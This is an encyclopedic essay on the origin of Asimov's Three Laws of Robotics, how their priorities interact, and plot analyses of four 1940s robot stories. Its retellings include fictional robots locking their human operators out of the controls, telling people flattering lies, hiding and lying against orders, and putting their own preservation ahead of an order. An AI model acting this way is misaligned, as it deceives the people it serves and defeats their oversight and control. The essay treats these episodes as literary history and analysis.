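# Robot obedience and harm to humans in science fiction, 1940s to 1960s

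## Where the Three Laws came from and what they say

In many stories and films from the 1940s to the 1960s, a human gives a machine built to serve people an order that would hurt someone if carried out. The best-known response to this problem is the Three Laws of Robotics, the ranked rules that the American writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) gave to the robots in his fiction. Roughly, a robot must not harm people, must obey people unless obedience would do harm, and must protect itself unless doing so would cause harm or disobedience. The three rules first appeared together in Asimov's magazine story "Runaround" in March 1942, and he kept refining them for more than forty years.

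### Robots before Asimov

The word "robot" is about twenty years older than the Laws. It comes from *R.U.R.* ("Rossum's Universal Robots"), a 1921 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. In the *IEEE Computer* article *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Clarke (1993) traces the word to the Czech *robota*, meaning forced work or compulsory service. In the play, Rossum uses biological methods to make robots for work. People lose their motivation and stop having children, statesmen send the robots to war, and finally the robots rebel and kill the remaining humans.

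Stories of artificial beings go back much further. Googe (2017) begins *I Ought to Be Thy Adam* with the metal helpers of the Greek god Hephaestus and with Pygmalion's statue, and observes that the early tales usually involve a single being, often made with divine help. Googe considers Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) the first narrative in which science creates the being. The golem of Prague, though, is a closer precedent for stories about robot obedience. In the legend, as the novelist Greg Bear retells it in *All the Robots and Isaac Asimov*, a rabbi brings a clay figure to life and instructs it to protect the Jews of the ghetto, but it proves too powerful and runs out of control. Frankenstein's creature, by contrast, is not a servant, and it turns on its maker out of misery after he abandons it at birth.

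In the pulps, the cheap American fiction magazines of the 1920s and 1930s, the robot was usually a metal thing that attacked its inventor. Asimov read these magazines as a teenager in his family's candy store in Brooklyn and grew tired of the plot. In *The Rest of the Robots*, Asimov (1964) summed it up as "robots were created and destroyed their creator", and wrote this three times in a row to make the reader feel the monotony. He partly blamed the First World War, because its poison gas and aerial bombing had made the evil or sacrilegious scientist a stock character, a new Faust whose knowledge destroys him.

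Asimov objected to the plot as an engineer would. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters, electric wiring has insulation and pressure cookers have safety valves. A robot is also an artifact, he reasoned, so its designers would build safeguards into it, and if they could design its thought processes, they could put the safeguards there. He allowed that the safeguards might be imperfect, but held that they would be as complete as people could make them. *Asimov's Robots Live On Twenty Years After His Death* (Brown, 2012) quotes a 1980 essay in which he described his robots as "sympathetic because they couldn't help it". The analogy with the knife is weaker than it looks, however, because a hilt protects the hand without understanding anything, while a rule against harm protects people only if the robot can recognise harm. Clarke points out that a robot has to exercise judgement even to decide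 whether a law applies to a particular case.

Harmless robots were not entirely new in 1940, as Asimov acknowledged in 1964 by pointing to the golden maids who help the lame Hephaestus walk in the *Iliad*. Asimov developed the idea in a series of connected stories, and he had a magazine to print them. Eight of the nine stories he later collected in *I, Robot* first appeared in *Astounding Science-Fiction*, edited by John W. Campbell Jr. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Campbell, John W, Jr*, *Astounding* dominated the genre during the Second World War as no magazine did before or since, and many of Campbell's writers acknowledged his profound influence on their careers. Campbell gave out ideas freely, which is one reason the authorship of the Laws is hard to settle.

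### The wording and the ranking

The speaker in Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, is Gregory Powell, an engineer stranded on Mercury with a robot that will not come back. He ticks off on his gloved fingers what he calls the three fundamental Rules of Robotics:

1. The First Law: "a robot may not injure a human being", nor may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm."
2. The Second Law: "a robot must obey the orders given it by human beings", with an exception "where such orders would conflict with the First Law."
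3. The Third Law: "a robot must protect its own existence", but only "as long as such protection does not conflict with the First or Second Laws."

The exceptions in the laws rank human safety above orders, and both above the robot's survival. Clarke infers that nobody can use such a robot as a tool or accomplice in battery, murder or suicide, and that the robot must stop a task it has already begun if continuing would injure someone.

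In the stories, the Laws put into words the basic design of a robot's brain, so the robot does not consult them like a rule book. The brain is positronic, a fictional technology of platinum-iridium sponge in which the creation and destruction of positrons marks out the paths of thought. Asimov admitted that he had no idea how anyone would do this. In "Runaround", Powell explains that each Law sets up a "potential", a push of a certain strength towards or away from an act. When a robot walks into danger, the Third Law pushes it back. If a human has ordered it into the danger, the Second Law pushes it forward, normally with greater strength, and the robot keeps going. The ranking holds because one push outweighs another, and a manufacturer can change the balance. Powell's trouble starts because the robot's makers have strengthened its Third Law to protect an expensive machine.

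To see how the ranking works, suppose a family owns a Three Laws robot, and years ago the parents told it to lock the doors at ten every night. That is a standing order, an instruction or a purpose built in by the makers that stays in force until someone cancels it. This evening, with a blizzard coming, the father adds, "Let nobody in tonight." That is an order, an instruction that a human gives a machine at a particular moment. At eleven the daughter, whom nobody expected until the weekend, knocks at the door. If the robot keeps it shut, it shows literal obedience, because it follows the father's words but misses their purpose, which was to keep his family safe. If it lets her in, it performs an override, which means refusing or reversing an order to prevent harm.

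The Three Laws require the robot to open the door because the First Law forbids it to allow harm through inaction. Without that clause, the Second Law would require the robot to obey the father, because the cold, and not the robot, would be harming the girl. With the clause, the robot must even go out into the snow to fetch her if she has collapsed at the gate, although the cold may crack its joints, because the First Law also overrides the Third Law's requirement that a robot protect itself.

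In his autobiographical writings, Asimov traced the inaction clause to "The Latest Decalogue", Arthur Hugh Clough's satire on the Ten Commandments, which includes the couplet "Thou shalt not kill, but needst not strive / officiously to keep alive". Clough was mocking people who think they have done their duty once they have refrained from murder. The inaction clause requires robots to try to protect people from harm as well.

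The Laws are a safety design, but Asimov also used them to generate plots, and the stories he sold were about the design going wrong. He wrote that there was "just enough ambiguity" in their sixty-one words to supply the conflicts he needed, and that to his relief he could always find a new angle.

### Memoir against print

The evidence for the origin of the Laws consists of dated magazine issues and what people, mostly Asimov, remembered of meetings and conversations. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Asimov, Isaac* dates his three volumes of memoirs to 1979, 1980 and 1994.

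| Date | Event | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|
| January 1939 | "I, Robot" by Eando Binder in *Amazing Stories* | Print |
| 3 May 1939 | Asimov's meeting with the Binder brothers | Recollection |
| September 1940 | "Robbie" in *Super Science Stories*, under the title "Strange Playfellow" | Print |
| 23 December 1940 | Conversation between Asimov and Campbell about rules for robots | Recollection |
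| April 1941 | "Reason" in *Astounding*, with a hint of the Second Law | Print |
| May 1941 | "Liar!" in *Astounding*, with the First Law | Print |
| March 1942 | "Runaround" in *Astounding*, with all three Laws | Print |
| 1950 | The book *I, Robot*, with revised texts of "Robbie" and "Reason" | Print |

Earl and Otto Binder wrote "I, Robot" under their joint pen name, "Eando Binder". The story introduced Adam Link, a decent robot whom people misunderstand. Asimov met the brothers at a gathering of the Queens Science Fiction Society in New York. He admired their story, and three days later he began one of his own about a "sympathetic and noble robot". This was "Robbie", in which a mute robot nursemaid saves the little girl who loves it. Campbell turned it down later that month because it resembled Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy", which he had published the previous December. Frederik Pohl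 bought it for *Super Science Stories* and changed the title to one that Asimov disliked. Asimov's 1950 book *I, Robot* has the same title as the Binders' story.

In 1964 Asimov wrote that he began his new kind of robot story in 1940, but according to the account of the Binder meeting, he was already working on "Robbie" in May 1939. He may have been thinking of the publication date, but the discrepancy shows that recollections from a quarter of a century later can be imprecise.

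The usual account of the Laws' origin centres on a conversation between Asimov and Campbell on 23 December 1940. In a short history for Kirkus Reviews, Andrew Liptak describes Asimov pitching a story idea about a telepathic robot and Campbell replying with the rules that robots would have to follow. Asimov told it much the same way. In *Asimov's robotics FAQ*, a first-person account in questions and answers, he says it always seemed to him that Campbell had invented the Laws. Whenever he told Campbell this, Campbell answered that they were already in Asimov's stories and that Asimov had not bothered to isolate them. "Perhaps he was right," Asimov adds. Some years later their friend Randall Garrett, also a writer, suggested that the Laws had come out of a symbiotic partnership between the two men, and Asimov enthusiastically adopted the suggestion.

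Later writers differ on how the Laws were formulated. Bear writes that Campbell abstracted the rules from the stories and presented them as a *fait accompli*, while Clarke has the two men formulating them together. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* reports both Asimov's attribution and Campbell's demurral. None of these accounts comes from a witness, since only Asimov and Campbell took part in the conversation. Asimov's own emphasis also varied. In the note that introduces the Laws in *The Rest of the Robots*, he writes that he "made use of" them and does not mention Campbell.

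A passage on 1000Kitap, a site where readers post extracts from books, purportedly quotes what Campbell said that day: robots cannot do any harm to human beings, they have to obey orders without doing harm, and they have to protect themselves without doing harm or being disobedient. The site is a poor source for the exact wording of a private conversation. But if the passage is even roughly right, Campbell gave Asimov the complete ranking and left out the inaction clause.

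The printed record is compatible with that. Liptak counts "Reason" among the stories where the seeds of the rules were already present, but it has only a character's remark that the robots "are guaranteed to be subordinate". "Liar!", published five months after the conversation, has what Asimov later quoted as the "fundamental law" of robots: "On no conditions is a human being to be injured in any way". It applies "even when such injury is directly ordered by another human". Asimov considered this a version of the First and Second Laws together. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction counts it as the First Law alone, which seems more accurate, because the sentence assumes obedience and limits it rather than creating a duty to obey. The earliest printed form of Asimov's rule therefore already covered a human ordering harm, but it did not mention harm that a robot merely allows. That half of the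 First Law is in "Runaround", published ten months later.

Asimov's account of the conversation fits the magazines, which printed the prohibition on harm soon after the talk and the full set of Laws the following year, but this does not prove that the conversation took place as he described it. Lists of his fiction in order of completion add little evidence because they are not independent of his account. ITTDB's *List of Asimov Fiction*, for example, takes most of its completion dates from his autobiographies. People also mean different things when they date the Laws. Clarke calls them "the 1940 Laws", after the conversation; the publisher's blurb in a British paperback of *The Rest of the Robots* gives 1941; and counting from the full printed text gives 1942.

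The 1950 book *I, Robot* further obscured the record. It gathered nine stories into a loose recollection of the life of Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist first seen in "Liar!", and Asimov revised "Robbie" and "Reason" to acknowledge the Three Laws. In the book version of "Reason", the three laws of robotics "held. They had to." That line was not in the version *Astounding* published in April 1941, eleven months before the Laws appeared as a set. The added material also fits the story awkwardly, because the robot protects human lives even though it has concluded that humans as it has heard of them do not exist. Asimov's early robots had safeguards that he assumed and had not yet spelled out, but a reader who knows these stories only from the book will naturally suppose that they had the Laws from the start.

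### Two claims of precedence

The stronger candidate for a forerunner of the Three Laws comes from the Binders' robot, Adam Link. In "Adam Link's Vengeance" (1940), he thinks to himself, "A robot must never kill a human, of his own free will." This rule appeared in print at least some months before "Liar!", and Asimov had met the Binders and admired their robot. It deserves more notice than it usually gets.

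Adam Link's rule differs from the First Law in two ways. He arrives at it by conscience, so he could presumably break it, whereas the First Law is built into the brains of Asimov's robots. His rule also ends with the phrase "of his own free will", which may not cover a robot that kills on a human's orders, since such a robot is arguably not acting freely. The wording in "Liar!" explicitly forbids harm even under a direct order.

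In *The First Three Laws of Robotics* (Black Gate, 2017), Steve Carper identifies three robot laws that appeared nine months before "Runaround", in William P. McGivern's farce "Sidney, the Screwloose Robot" (*Fantastic Adventures*, June 1941). Sidney's inventors tell him that three laws will govern his behaviour: "You must be industrious, you must be efficient, you must be useful." Sidney turns out to be the laziest robot in the world and gets drunk on penetrating oil. Only love for an inventor's sister makes him willing to work, until he gets drunk again. Carper suggests, as a heresy, that Campbell or Asimov noticed the story and expanded one law into three.

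Carper seems to have made a valuable discovery, an earlier printed use of the phrase "three laws" for rules that a robot must follow. The evidence that it influenced Asimov is much weaker. McGivern's laws don't mention harm and aren't ranked, so Asimov could have taken little from them beyond the number three. The story's joke is that its robot, Sidney, ignores them. The rule that human safety outranks a human order had already appeared in "Liar!" a month before McGivern's story. If Asimov's conversation with Campbell really took place in December 1940, all three rules had been proposed six months before McGivern's story went on sale. That date depends on Asimov's memory, and Carper's theory remains barely plausible for a reader who distrusts it.

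Carper names two different stories as the origin of the First Law. In the essay as Black Gate published it, he says that Asimov introduced the law in "Reason". In the version on his own site, he moves it back to the September 1940 story that became "Robbie". Asimov rewrote both stories for the 1950 book, and the rewriting probably misled Carper.

There may be no clear answer to who first had a given idea in science fiction. *A Conversation with Isaac Asimov*, which Ingersoll (1987) edited for the journal *Science Fiction Studies*, records a conversation from October 1976. In it, Asimov said that science fiction writers treated ideas as common property. He thought they borrowed so freely that nobody could tell whose idea it had been originally. He said that other writers used his Three Laws and were welcome to them.

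### What stories, memoirs, surveys and experiments can show

In the same conversation, Asimov gave an example of a story that did not reflect his beliefs. He had written dozens of stories to show that people need not fear robots, but when an editor asked him for the ultimate robot story, he wrote "That Thou Art Mindful of Him", in which the robots do end up a danger to human beings. Indignant readers wrote in, and he answered that he had thought up a dramatic story and was not going to let his own beliefs get in the way. A story is good evidence of what a writer portrayed, and a magazine date is good evidence of when the public could first read it, but neither establishes what the writer believed.

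Memoirs, prefaces and interviews are evidence of an author's intentions, but they are written or given later, usually when the author knows which of his ideas became famous. In 1964 Asimov wrote that he had set out to replace the Faustian robot with a product of engineering. This is reliable evidence of how he understood his work in 1964, and fairly good evidence of what he had wanted at twenty. He is much less reliable on his influence. He also claimed there that robots of the old murderous type had become rare in the better magazines because such a robot would violate the First Law. He had an interest in this explanation of other people's writing, and testing it would require counting the stories and finding out why their authors wrote them as they did.

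The angry letters show that some readers had come to expect safe robots from Asimov, but people who write to authors are not a representative sample of the public. A survey can establish what a larger group believes about robots, but it cannot by itself separate people who got their beliefs from fiction from people who liked the fiction because they already held those beliefs. Researchers would need an experiment in which they show a story or film to some people and not to others, then compare the two groups. The result would hold only for those people, that story or film, and the length of time the researchers waited before asking.

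## Orders against danger in Asimov's stories, 1941 to 1947

In four of the stories Asimov published between 1941 and 1947, a robot does something its owners did not expect, and they have to work out why. The last of them, "Little Lost Robot", came out in March 1947. "Reason" and "Liar!" appeared before "Runaround", but "Runaround" is the best place to start because its characters explain how the Laws conflict inside a robot's brain.

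### Speedy and the selenium pool

Asimov sets "Runaround" on Mercury in 2015. Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan work for United States Robots and Mechanical Men, which makes the robots, and have come to see whether an abandoned mining station is worth reopening. Within twelve hours, the banks of photo-cells that shield them from the sun are failing, and the repair takes a kilogram of selenium. Pools of selenium lie on the surface, but the men's suits protect them for only about twenty minutes in direct sunlight. Donovan therefore sends Speedy, a robot of the new SPD model, to the nearest pool, seventeen miles away.

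Five hours later Speedy has not come back. Donovan follows its signal for two hours and marks its positions on a map, which shows that Speedy has gone around the pool four times in a rough circle. When the men get near enough to call, the robot sways, recites Gilbert and Sullivan and wants to play catch, and Donovan thinks it is drunk.

Powell finds the cause by asking Donovan for the exact words of the order. Donovan had said, "Speedy, we need some selenium," told the robot where to find it, and added, "Go get it." He didn't make it sound urgent because the job seemed routine, so the Second Law set up only a weak potential. Speedy's Third Law, however, had been strengthened because he costs as much as a battleship. Volcanic gas at the pool contains carbon monoxide, which combines with iron at Mercury's temperatures and so eats away at a robot. The gas gets thicker towards the pool, and Speedy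 stays at the distance where the push away from it equals the pull of the order. Powell thinks this balance also explains Speedy's drunkenness, because it disrupts half the paths in the robot's brain.

EBSCO's reference entry on the robot books correctly describes the clash as self-preservation balancing obedience at that distance. A Vanderbilt University Libraries exhibit on Asimov's story describes it as a clash between preserving human life and the robot preserving itself, but the First Law would have settled that conflict at once. The mistake is understandable because the men will die without the selenium. Donovan's order left that out, however, and Powell's diagnosis involves only the Second and Third Laws. If Donovan had told Speedy that their lives depended on the errand, the First Law's inaction clause would presumably have made the robot go through the gas.

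### A model of the balance

Asimov gives no formula for the potentials. The following model is only an illustration, with made-up numbers.

Suppose the order pulls the robot towards the pool with a constant strength O. The danger pushes it back with strength k/r, where r is the robot's distance from the source of the gas, and k is larger if there is more gas or if the robot has a stronger Third Law. The robot stops where the two are equal:

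O = k/r, so r = k/O

The robot moves back out if it drifts closer than its balance distance, where the danger outweighs the order, and moves back in if it drifts further away, where the order outweighs the danger. If the selenium begins at r = 2, a robot with a balance distance of 2 or less reaches it.

| Case | k | O | Balance distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robot, casual order | 4 | 2 | 2 | Reaches the pool |
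| Speedy, casual order | 20 | 2 | 10 | Circles at 10 |
| Speedy, urgent order | 20 | 10 | 2 | Reaches the pool |
| Speedy, casual order, extra gas | 30 | 2 | 15 | Circles at 15 |

If the Laws were strictly ranked, Speedy's behaviour would be impossible, because any order, however casual, would outweigh any danger to the robot. In the model, an ordinary robot obeys even a casual order, but a robot whose makers have raised k obeys only an urgent one.

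The model is simpler than the story in two respects. It fixes the robot's distance from the pool but doesn't explain why the robot circles it, and neither does Powell, unless the drunkenness is the reason. The model also suggests an easy remedy, which is to repeat the order urgently. Powell does shout "Come here" when he first sees Speedy, but the robot answers with a nursery-rhyme jumble and runs away. Donovan then assumes that further orders are useless. Presumably a robot in that condition no longer takes them in, but Asimov does not dwell on the point, though the plot depends on it.

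### Why only a person in danger breaks the deadlock

Donovan proposes increasing the danger, since they cannot change the order. Oxalic acid gives off carbon monoxide when heated, and the station's laboratory has plenty of it. The men bring back three-litre jars, which burst on the hot ground behind Speedy, and the robot backs away from the new gas and runs towards them. Then it slows, turns and drifts back to its old path. In the model, the acid raises k from 20 to 30 and moves the circle out from 10 to 15, and both return to their old values when the gas disperses. Powell realises that seven tons of acid would not have been enough, because "we can only change the position of balance".

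Unlike the other two laws, the First Law exerts a pull unrelated to the pool. It draws the robot towards the person in danger, and the makers have set it far above the other two. If it has a strength of 100 in the model, it meets no opposition at a distance of 10, where the order and the danger cancel out at 2 each. Even at the edge of the pool, the danger would push back with a strength of only 10.

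Powell therefore walks into the sunlight until he has gone too far to return on his own, and calls to Speedy that he is dying. Donovan asks whether the First Law still holds in a half-crazy robot, and Powell can only answer that they have to take the chance. If the First Law always overrode the other laws simply because it came first, there would be no risk. Speedy hesitates, takes a step, recites more verse, and finally comes to its senses and carries Powell into the shade.

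Donovan then orders Speedy to bring selenium "at all cost", and the robot returns in 42 minutes and three seconds. The men treat this as confirmation of their diagnosis, but the evidence is weaker than they assume because Donovan changed the wording of the order and also sent the robot to a different pool. That pool may have had no gas around it, in which case a casual order might have worked just as well.

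### The robots that need a rider

To get near Speedy, Powell and Donovan use two of the six robots that an expedition left in the station's basement ten years before. These robots are huge and slow, and they reply "Yes, Master" to everything. When Powell tells one to follow him, it apologises and makes a stirrup of its hands, because it is not allowed to move without a person on its shoulders.

Powell works out why these robots cannot take a step without a human driver. When they were new, a ban on robots on Earth seemed likely, and the makers fought it by building in what he calls "good, healthy slave complexes". A robot that needs a driver looks safe to a nervous customer. Donovan remarks that this did not help the makers, and Powell agrees. On Mercury the feature endangers the men, because they can't send one of these robots into the sunlight without going along.

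The restriction on moving without a rider also turns out to be weaker than the First Law. When Powell dismounts and walks towards Speedy, his old robot follows him riderless, apologises for it, and explains that he is in danger. He orders it to stay away and then to stop, but it obeys neither order. His plan depends on being in danger, so the robot's attempt to save him is spoiling his only chance of rescue. The First Law requires a robot to intervene even when a person has a good reason for taking a risk, and Asimov built "Little Lost Robot" on the same difficulty five years later.

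Customers in the stories also get promises about the Laws. In "Robbie" (Asimov, 1950, *I, Robot*), the father assures his wife that a robot would stop working long before its First Law could go wrong, and that harm to a human is "a mathematical impossibility". He learned this in a long discussion when he bought the robot.

### "Reason": a robot that rejects its makers

Unlike Speedy, which accepts that Donovan is entitled to give it orders, the robot in "Reason" accepts no human orders at all. Powell and Donovan are now on a space station that collects the sun's energy and beams it to Earth and other planets. They have just assembled QT-1, or Cutie, a model meant to run such a station without people. Cutie starts from the certainty that it exists because it thinks. It sees that the two men are soft, burn food for energy and fall into a coma every night, and concludes that they could not have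 made anything as good as itself. It decides that its maker must be the energy converter, which everybody on the station serves and which it calls the Master. It also believes that Earth and the stars are illusions.

Cutie converts the station's other robots. Donovan finds them kneeling in front of one of the machines and orders them to strip, clean and reassemble it by the end of the day. None of them moves. He spits at the machine and shouts, "Do as I say!" Two robots then carry him out, and Cutie bars both men from the control room. Cutie treats them kindly, promising them food, clothing and shelter for as long as they live.

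An approaching electron storm will cross the beam to Earth, and if the beam shifts even slightly, it will burn hundreds of square miles. The men try to persuade Cutie to let them back to the controls. They assemble a simple robot while Cutie watches, but Cutie replies that they have only put together parts the Master created. They point to the books in the library, which Cutie has read and considers stories the Master supplied for limited minds. Powell concludes that reasoning can prove anything from suitable assumptions, and that Cutie will never give up its own assumptions.

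After the storm passes, Cutie brings the day's readings to Powell, who sees from the graph that the robot held the beam on its target far more steadily than safety required. Powell's excitement annoys Cutie, which knows of no receiving station and only kept the dials where the Master wanted them.

Powell explains the mutiny by the ranking of the Laws. Cutie knows it can handle the beam better than the men can, and the First Law requires it to keep people from harm, so it has to disobey the men and shut them out. On this reading, the First Law overrides their orders. Powell cites the Laws by number, so the explanation probably dates from the 1950 revision. He has to add that Cutie protects people "whether he knows it or not", although in "Runaround" he describes a potential that arises when a robot is walking into danger "and knows it".

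A simpler explanation is that the makers built Cutie to keep the beam steady, and Cutie goes on fulfilling that standing order for reasons of its own. People are safe because the job they gave the robot happens to protect them. When Donovan objects to the cult, Powell asks what difference it makes what Cutie believes if it can handle the station. He suggests sending new QT robots there to learn the religion before they take over other stations. This is reasonable as long as Earth needs a steady beam. If the receiving station broke down and somebody had to switch the beam off, the men couldn't get Cutie to do it, and twenty robots would be on its side.

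### "Liar!": a robot that will not hurt anyone's feelings

Susan Calvin, the central human figure of the robot stories, finds the cause of the problem in "Liar!" and "Little Lost Robot". In the framing narrative of the 1950 book, she is born in 1982, earns a doctorate in 2008, and then joins U.S. Robots as a "robopsychologist", the first great practitioner of a new science. She calculates how a positronic brain will respond to a given stimulus. At seventy-five, about to retire, she tells a reporter that robots are "a cleaner, better breed than we are".

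Calvin is thirty-eight in "Liar!" The company has accidentally produced a robot, RB-34 or Herbie, that can read minds, and nobody knows which of the 75,234 operations in making its brain went wrong. Four people share the secret: Calvin, the director Alfred Lanning, the mathematician Peter Bogert and a young company officer, Milton Ashe.

Each of the three experts goes to Herbie alone and hears something welcome. Calvin is secretly in love with Ashe, and Herbie tells her that Ashe loves her and that the pretty visitor she remembers was only his cousin. Bogert wants Lanning's job, and Herbie tells him that Lanning has already resigned and named him as successor. Herbie also tells Bogert that he is a better mathematician than the robot, but solves an equation for Lanning in a way that supports Lanning in a quarrel with Bogert. Then Ashe mentions to Calvin that he is about to marry the visitor.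 Bogert, sure of his promotion, defies Lanning, who knows nothing about a resignation.

The two men confront Herbie together, and it says nothing, since either answer would hurt one of them. Calvin has just worked out why from her own humiliation. She asks Bogert to recite the First Law and then asks what kind of harm it covers. "Any kind," he replies. Herbie has the same Law as every other robot, but an ordinary robot can perceive only physical harm, such as broken bones and burns. Herbie also perceives disappointment and wounded pride directly, so it tells each person what they want to hear. EBSCO describes Calvin's work in the stories as dealing with robots' interpretations of "harm", and here the interpretation depends on what the robot can sense.

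Calvin takes revenge by ordering Herbie, who knows what went wrong in its assembly, to tell Lanning and Bogert. They say they want the answer, but Herbie can see that deep down they do not want it from a machine. Giving the answer would hurt their pride, but knowing that Herbie is withholding it would hurt them too. Calvin repeats this dilemma until the robot screams and collapses for good. Lanning accuses her of doing it on purpose, and she does not deny it.

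In "Runaround" the Second and Third Laws balance each other, and Powell can break the balance by invoking the First. Herbie is caught between two harms that both fall under the First Law, so no higher law can settle the conflict. One of these harms would come from inaction, since Herbie would cause it by staying silent. The 1941 wording of the First Law lacked the inaction clause, but its phrase "in any way" is broad enough to cover this case.

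Herbie's lies are also bad at preventing harm. Calvin would have been somewhat disappointed if Herbie had told her the truth on the first day, but she suffers much more after a few days of hope. Herbie reacts to the pain it can see at that moment and ignores what will follow. Herbie also shows that a robot can go wrong by paying too little attention to what people say. When Lanning tells it plainly that they want the answer, it replies that he doesn't mean it.

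AuthorWars' bibliographic listing *Liar!* gives translated titles from 1954 onwards, starting with Swedish, then Spanish in 1956 and Japanese in 1961. Herbie's story therefore had readers well beyond the American magazines during the period, though the listing does not record their reactions.

### "Little Lost Robot": an insult taken as an order

"Little Lost Robot", which British television adapted in 1962, is about a literal-minded robot whose makers have deliberately removed half of its First Law. New Haven Review's *Isaac Asimov* compares the opening to that of a detective story, in which experts arrive to solve a problem. Here the experts are Calvin and Bogert, who come to find a missing robot at Hyper Base, a secret government project on the asteroids that is developing a drive for interstellar travel. A cargo ship that should be carrying 62 NS-2 robots, known as Nestors, has 63, and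 nobody can tell which is the extra one.

Calvin learns that the physicists at Hyper Base sometimes work in weak gamma radiation, which is harmless to a person for half an hour or so but destroys a positronic brain. Ordinary robots kept rushing in to drag them out. If the field was very weak, the robot got the person out and work stopped. If it was a little stronger, the robot collapsed before reaching them and the base lost an expensive machine. The staff argued with the robots, who replied that a man might forget the time and stay too long. The staff then sternly ordered them to keep out, but this also failed because robots must put human safety before obedience.

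The government therefore had U.S. Robots make twelve Nestors whose First Law forbids them to harm a human being but lacks the inaction clause. The company agreed because the government offered it a fortune and threatened it with anti-robot legislation. Everybody involved kept the change secret, since the authorities had always defended robots to the public by pointing to an unbreakable First Law. The makers left the serial numbers off all the Nestors to hide the modified ones, so one of them can now vanish among the others. The company never asked Calvin, and she says she would have resigned.

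#### The falling weight

Bogert thinks the change is harmless because a modified robot still may not hurt anyone. Calvin answers that such a robot could let go of a heavy weight above a person without breaking the Law, if it knew it was strong and quick enough to catch the weight before it landed. It could then decide not to catch the weight, and the person would die. The shortened Law permits this because the robot has only failed to act.

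Bogert calls this a stretch of the imagination. A better objection is that a robot that meant to kill would already break the Law by letting go, because it would expect the person to die. Calvin's example avoids this only because the robot changes its mind after releasing the weight, or because the Law depends on what the robot is able to do and not on what it intends. Her example still shows a real weakness, since applying a ban on harmful acts requires dividing behaviour into separate acts and judging each by what the robot expects at the time. The inaction clause makes this division unimportant, because the robot must catch the weight whatever it was thinking when it let go.

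Calvin also argues from psychology that robots are physically and to some extent mentally superior to people, that every normal being resents domination by an inferior, and that only the First Law keeps a robot obedient. Bogert points out that the other modified Nestors have shown no such resentment. The first of them have worked at the base for nine months, and if anything they are unusually friendly.

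#### The order

Gerald Black, a young physicist, was the last person to see the missing robot, Nestor 10. He had broken a piece of equipment and fallen behind, and the robot kept pestering him to repeat an old experiment. Calvin presses him for his exact words and tone. He had told the robot, "Go lose yourself," along with a string of insults that he is mortified to repeat in front of her.

Black tells Nestor 10 to lose itself, meaning that it should go away, and the robot hides among 62 robots identical to itself. Bogert rather admires this. He explains that no other order can outweigh Black's, because it came with the greatest possible urgency from the person with the best right to command this robot. Nestor 10 even lies to Calvin after she strictly orders it to tell the truth.

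#### Finding one robot among sixty-three

The general in charge has already asked each robot whether it has worked at the base, and all 63 have said no. Calvin spends five hours asking them all the same questions. Bogert compares the wording and timing of the recorded answers and finds only ordinary variation. Calvin wants a difference visible to the naked eye rather than a statistical one, because a mistake would let Nestor 10 get away. If she can't find one, she is ready to destroy all 63 robots, at thirty thousand dollars each.

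The next test relies on the missing clause. A man sits in a chair, surrounded by robots in wooden cells. A weight falls towards him, and a force beam knocks it aside at the last moment. The 62 normal robots have to jump forward each time, even after they must have realised that the man is safe, but Nestor 10 is free to sit still. The experimenters drop the weight ten times, and all 63 robots jump every time because Nestor 10 copies the others. Bogert had hoped to catch it by surprise on the first drop, but a robot chooses an action about as fast as it performs a forced one, so the timings don't identify Nestor 10.

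Calvin then tries to make copying impossible. She puts electric cables between the robots and the man and tells the robots that touching them means death, although a relay will actually cut the current. The First Law should still drive the normal robots forward. Nestor 10 has no clause requiring it to save anyone and no order to go, so the Third Law should keep it in its seat. When the weight falls, none of the 63 robots moves.

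When Calvin interviews the robots again, one after another gives the same explanation. A robot that died on the cables would not reach the man, so he would be lost in any case, and a robot that stayed alive might save someone else later. One of them had suggested this the night before and the others found it reasonable, but they don't know which robot it was. Nestor 10 could not act like the others, so it had persuaded them to stay seated as it would. The test failed because the robots were living together. The failure also shows that the complete First Law is less automatic than Calvin assumed, since 62 normal robots can be persuaded that a rescue is hopeless and stay in their seats while a man appears to be about to die.

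Calvin demands that the general separate the robots, and he refuses. Black then reports scratches on the inside of the lock of the robots' compartment, so Nestor 10 may be planning to leave with the ship. Calvin gives up on using the First Law to identify Nestor 10 and looks for another difference between it and the other robots. One difference is that the staff at Hyper Base taught the modified Nestors physics that the factory leaves out. Bogert suggests catching Nestor 10 with quick questions about radiation, but it could pretend not to know the answers, and the questions would put it on its guard.

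For the last test, Bogert sees each robot alone and tells it that gamma rays, which would kill it instantly, will lie between it and the person in danger. He advises it to stay where it is if it detects them. The robots are not allowed to talk to each other afterwards. Calvin herself plays the person in danger. The radiation is actually infrared, which cannot harm a robot. The normal Nestors can detect radiation but cannot tell one kind from another, so they believe the warning and stay put. Nestor 10 recognises the infrared as safe, expects all the others to jump up, and does so itself to look like them. It takes two steps before realising that it is the only one standing.

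The cable test had failed because Nestor 10 could pass an argument on to the other robots. This time it could not tell them anything, and it gave itself away by trying to imitate them. Calvin blames its pride, because it had forgotten, or did not want to remember, that other robots might know less than a human being.

When Calvin calls the robot to her, it comes slowly, saying that its orders are to be lost and that no one must find it. Then it lays an arm on her and forces her down. Black floods the room with gamma rays, and the robot collapses. Calvin says afterwards that it was trying to attack her and that the remains of the First Law were holding it back. She may be right, but Black acted within seconds, so nobody can know whether those remains would have been enough to protect her. It is also unclear whether the robot acted from resentment or obedience. Its last words partly express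 wounded vanity, as Calvin's theory predicts, and partly repeat the order Black had given it. The base destroys the other eleven modified Nestors, although there is no sign that any of them had done wrong.

### What tone of voice can change

In both "Runaround" and "Little Lost Robot", the investigators begin by asking a man to remember exactly what he said. Donovan's order in "Runaround" should have outweighed a danger but was too weak. In "Little Lost Robot", Black gave an order so strong that it overrode a later instruction to tell the truth. EBSCO identifies "nuances of language and command" as the subject of "Little Lost Robot", and the phrase also fits "Runaround". Neither man thought he was doing anything important when he spoke, but Calvin tells Black that a word, a gesture or an emphasis may be everything.

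An order cannot override a complete First Law, however forcefully someone gives it. The harshest orders could not keep ordinary robots out of the gamma fields, and Powell could not make the old robot leave him alone. In these scenes the Laws follow a fixed order of priority, but when the makers have altered one of them, the outcome depends on how strongly each Law applies. The company strengthened Speedy's Third Law, and after that the force of the order decided whether the robot obeyed. It removed half of Nestor 10's First Law, and Calvin began to fear that what was left would scarcely be strong enough to override the order to get lost.

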